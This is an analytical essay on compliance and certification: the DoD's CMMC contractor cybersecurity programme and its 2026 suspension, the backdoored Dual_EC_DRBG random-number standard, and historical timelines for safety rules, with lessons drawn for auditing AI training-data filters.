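For eight years the Defense Department mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Auditors found that many of the reports were wrong.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined whether contractors had adequate security controls, after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. Auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). Inside Defense reported that the contractors applied requirements such as multifactor authentication inconsistently and that the military services and agencies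 had no process for checking them. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to CSIS.

Neither group was large or random enough to show how common violations were across the industry. But ten failures out of ten make it very unlikely that most contractors were complying. If 80% had complied, a random sample of ten would contain only violators about once in ten million tries.

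Contractors calculate their own cybersecurity scores, on a scale from −203 to 110, and the results can be far off. MORSE Corp reported 104 in 2021, but a consultant it later hired calculated −142. The company left the old score in place for almost another year. It agreed to pay the government $4.6 million in a settlement, and Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in a separate case. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a security company, points out that the false statement creates liability even if no one broke into the network.

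#### Certification and its suspension

The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check compliance with the requirements it had already imposed. The first version drew criticism for its cost and complexity, and the department finished a simpler one in 2024. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Under Phase II, due a year later, many contractors that handle sensitive information would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, generally valid for three years.

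On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II of CMMC. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. Contracting officers had to remove the requirement for outside assessments from current solicitations and, at the next suitable amendment, from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still meet the NIST requirements and assess themselves, and the government will carry out a few assessments itself.

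There were too few assessors. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected about 35% of the defence industry to need an outside assessment and only 2% to qualify for self-assessment at the same level. On the department's figures, 35% is about 76,600 companies. CSIS found only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Each organisation would have had to assess more than 800 companies every three years, or over five a week.

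The cost was disputed. The department estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total as high as $594,000. CSIS explains that the higher figure can include new equipment, software and staff to meet requirements that had bound the company since 2017. The assessment would therefore have made a company that had never complied pay for security it had already promised.

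The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that over half supported the pause and some degree of reform, according to Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer. Davies also said assessors were asking how the government would now prove that contractors follow its rules, and acknowledged that the department had not resolved this.

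By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II among the options. The department had approved none of them. In the meantime, the main deterrent is the risk of a lawsuit over a false self-assessment. Ramish and Prince (2026) write in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause may increase this risk.

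#### How AI developers differ

Assessing tens of thousands of contractors mainly requires many people with a relatively common skill. In AI, a shortage of assessors would come from the expertise required. Few companies train the largest models, so a government would need perhaps a few dozen assessors, but they would have to understand pretraining data and model evaluation as well as the developers' staff do.

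A contractor's network also still exists when the assessor arrives, so the assessor can test it by trying to log in without a second factor. If the login succeeds, the contractor can fix the fault and keep the network. After a training run, an assessor has mostly records to examine, and the developer cannot fix a missing filter as easily.

Davies objects that certification is only a "point-in-time check", while threats to a network change constantly. The objection is weaker for checks on training data, because pretraining uses a particular collection of documents and then ends, so one inspection just before the run could reveal a great deal.

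### Dual_EC_DRBG, a faulty method in a standard

Computers need unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys. A random number generator starts from a secret internal state and calculates a stream of numbers from it. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later numbers and often the keys.

NIST included four such generators in a 2006 standard, SP 800-90. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, as a NIST cryptographer confirmed in the presentation *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014).

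#### How the weakness works

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. From the current state s, the generator calculates a new state s′ and an output:

s′ = x(s·P)

output = x(s′·Q), without its first 16 bits

At the next step the state becomes x(s′·P). An ordinary attacker who sees the output cannot work back to s′. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d·Q and kept the number d secret. That person can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover the point s′·Q, and then multiply it by d:

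d·(s′·Q) = s′·(d·Q) = s′·P

The first coordinate of this point is the generator's next state, so the person can predict the numbers that follow. The output looks normal to everyone else. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew d.

#### Warnings, certification and withdrawal

Cryptographers found problems with the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST adopted it. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) cites two independent studies from early 2006 that showed a bias in its output. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that anyone who knew a secret relation between the generator's elliptic-curve points could break it, but NIST left it in the standard.

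US agencies have to buy encryption products that have passed federal validation. Once Dual_EC_DRBG was approved, products that used it could pass validation and be sold to agencies. The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software toolkit. About 70 government vendors were still using the algorithm in September 2013, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

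Validation tested whether a product followed the specification, so it could not reveal a weakness in the specification. It could also miss faults that stopped a product from working. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, passed federal validation with a bug that made its version of Dual_EC_DRBG fail whenever anyone tried to use it. Its developers disclosed the bug in December 2013.

The method's reputation changed only after September 2013, when newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had tampered with encryption standards. NIST then "strongly" advised against using the method and reopened the standard for comment, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). On 21 April 2014, NIST announced that it had removed the method from the draft revision (NIST 2014).

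For *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology had outside experts examine how NIST came to issue a weak cryptographic standard. The experts found that NIST had lacked expertise in parts of cryptography and had trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response.

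The method remained in products already in use after its withdrawal. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had altered the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of the point Q, probably to gain the ability to decrypt the traffic.

#### Could a training standard fail in the same way?

If a standards body had to choose a data filter today, it would probably depend on the few companies that have built one at full scale, much as NIST depended on the NSA. Those companies might recommend a weak filter because it was cheap, without intending to deceive anyone. A certificate that a developer had run this filter correctly would then give little protection, even though it was accurate.

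SP 800-90 specified four random number generators, so vendors who distrusted one of them could use another. A standard on AI training could offer a similar choice.

Outside experts would find it harder to detect a flaw in an AI training-data filter. Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator from its published specification alone, because the generator was a few lines of mathematics. A filter's effect depends on the documents it processes and the model trained on them, and developers keep both secret. Replacing a bad filter also means training a new model, whereas a software update is usually enough to replace a bad generator.

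### How long each requirement took

The gaps in the table below depend on the starting point. The first three cases start at the earliest practical use of a technique, even if that version was expensive or unreliable. The defence contractor case starts when NIST published its requirements, although most of the security measures in them were older. Dual_EC_DRBG was a technique that needed to be removed, so its row runs from the first public evidence of a flaw to NIST's withdrawal.

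| Case | Start | Binding duty or withdrawal | Years | Who opposed or delayed it | What broke the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | 1852, pressure tests on steamboats | 1907, Massachusetts factory rules | 55 | States that left safety to owners and insurers; later, some manufacturers | Two factory explosions, then manufacturers' wish for one code |
| Car exhaust | 1950s, Houdry's converter | 1975 models, interim limits | About 20 | Carmakers | Deadlines in the statute, California's stricter limits and unleaded petrol |
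| Air bags | 1973, first cars on sale | 1989, automatic protection in all new cars; 1998, air bags | 16 and 25 | Carmakers and two administrations | The 1983 Supreme Court ruling, the 1984 rule and a 1991 act of Congress |
| Defence contractors' security | 2015, NIST SP 800-171 | End of 2017, security duty; outside certification suspended in 2026 | 2 for the duty; 11 so far for general outside checks | Small contractors and the Small Business Administration | A contract clause for the duty; nothing yet for the outside checks |
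| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006, published evidence of a flaw | 2014, withdrawal | 8 | NIST, which relied on the NSA's advice | The 2013 leaks |
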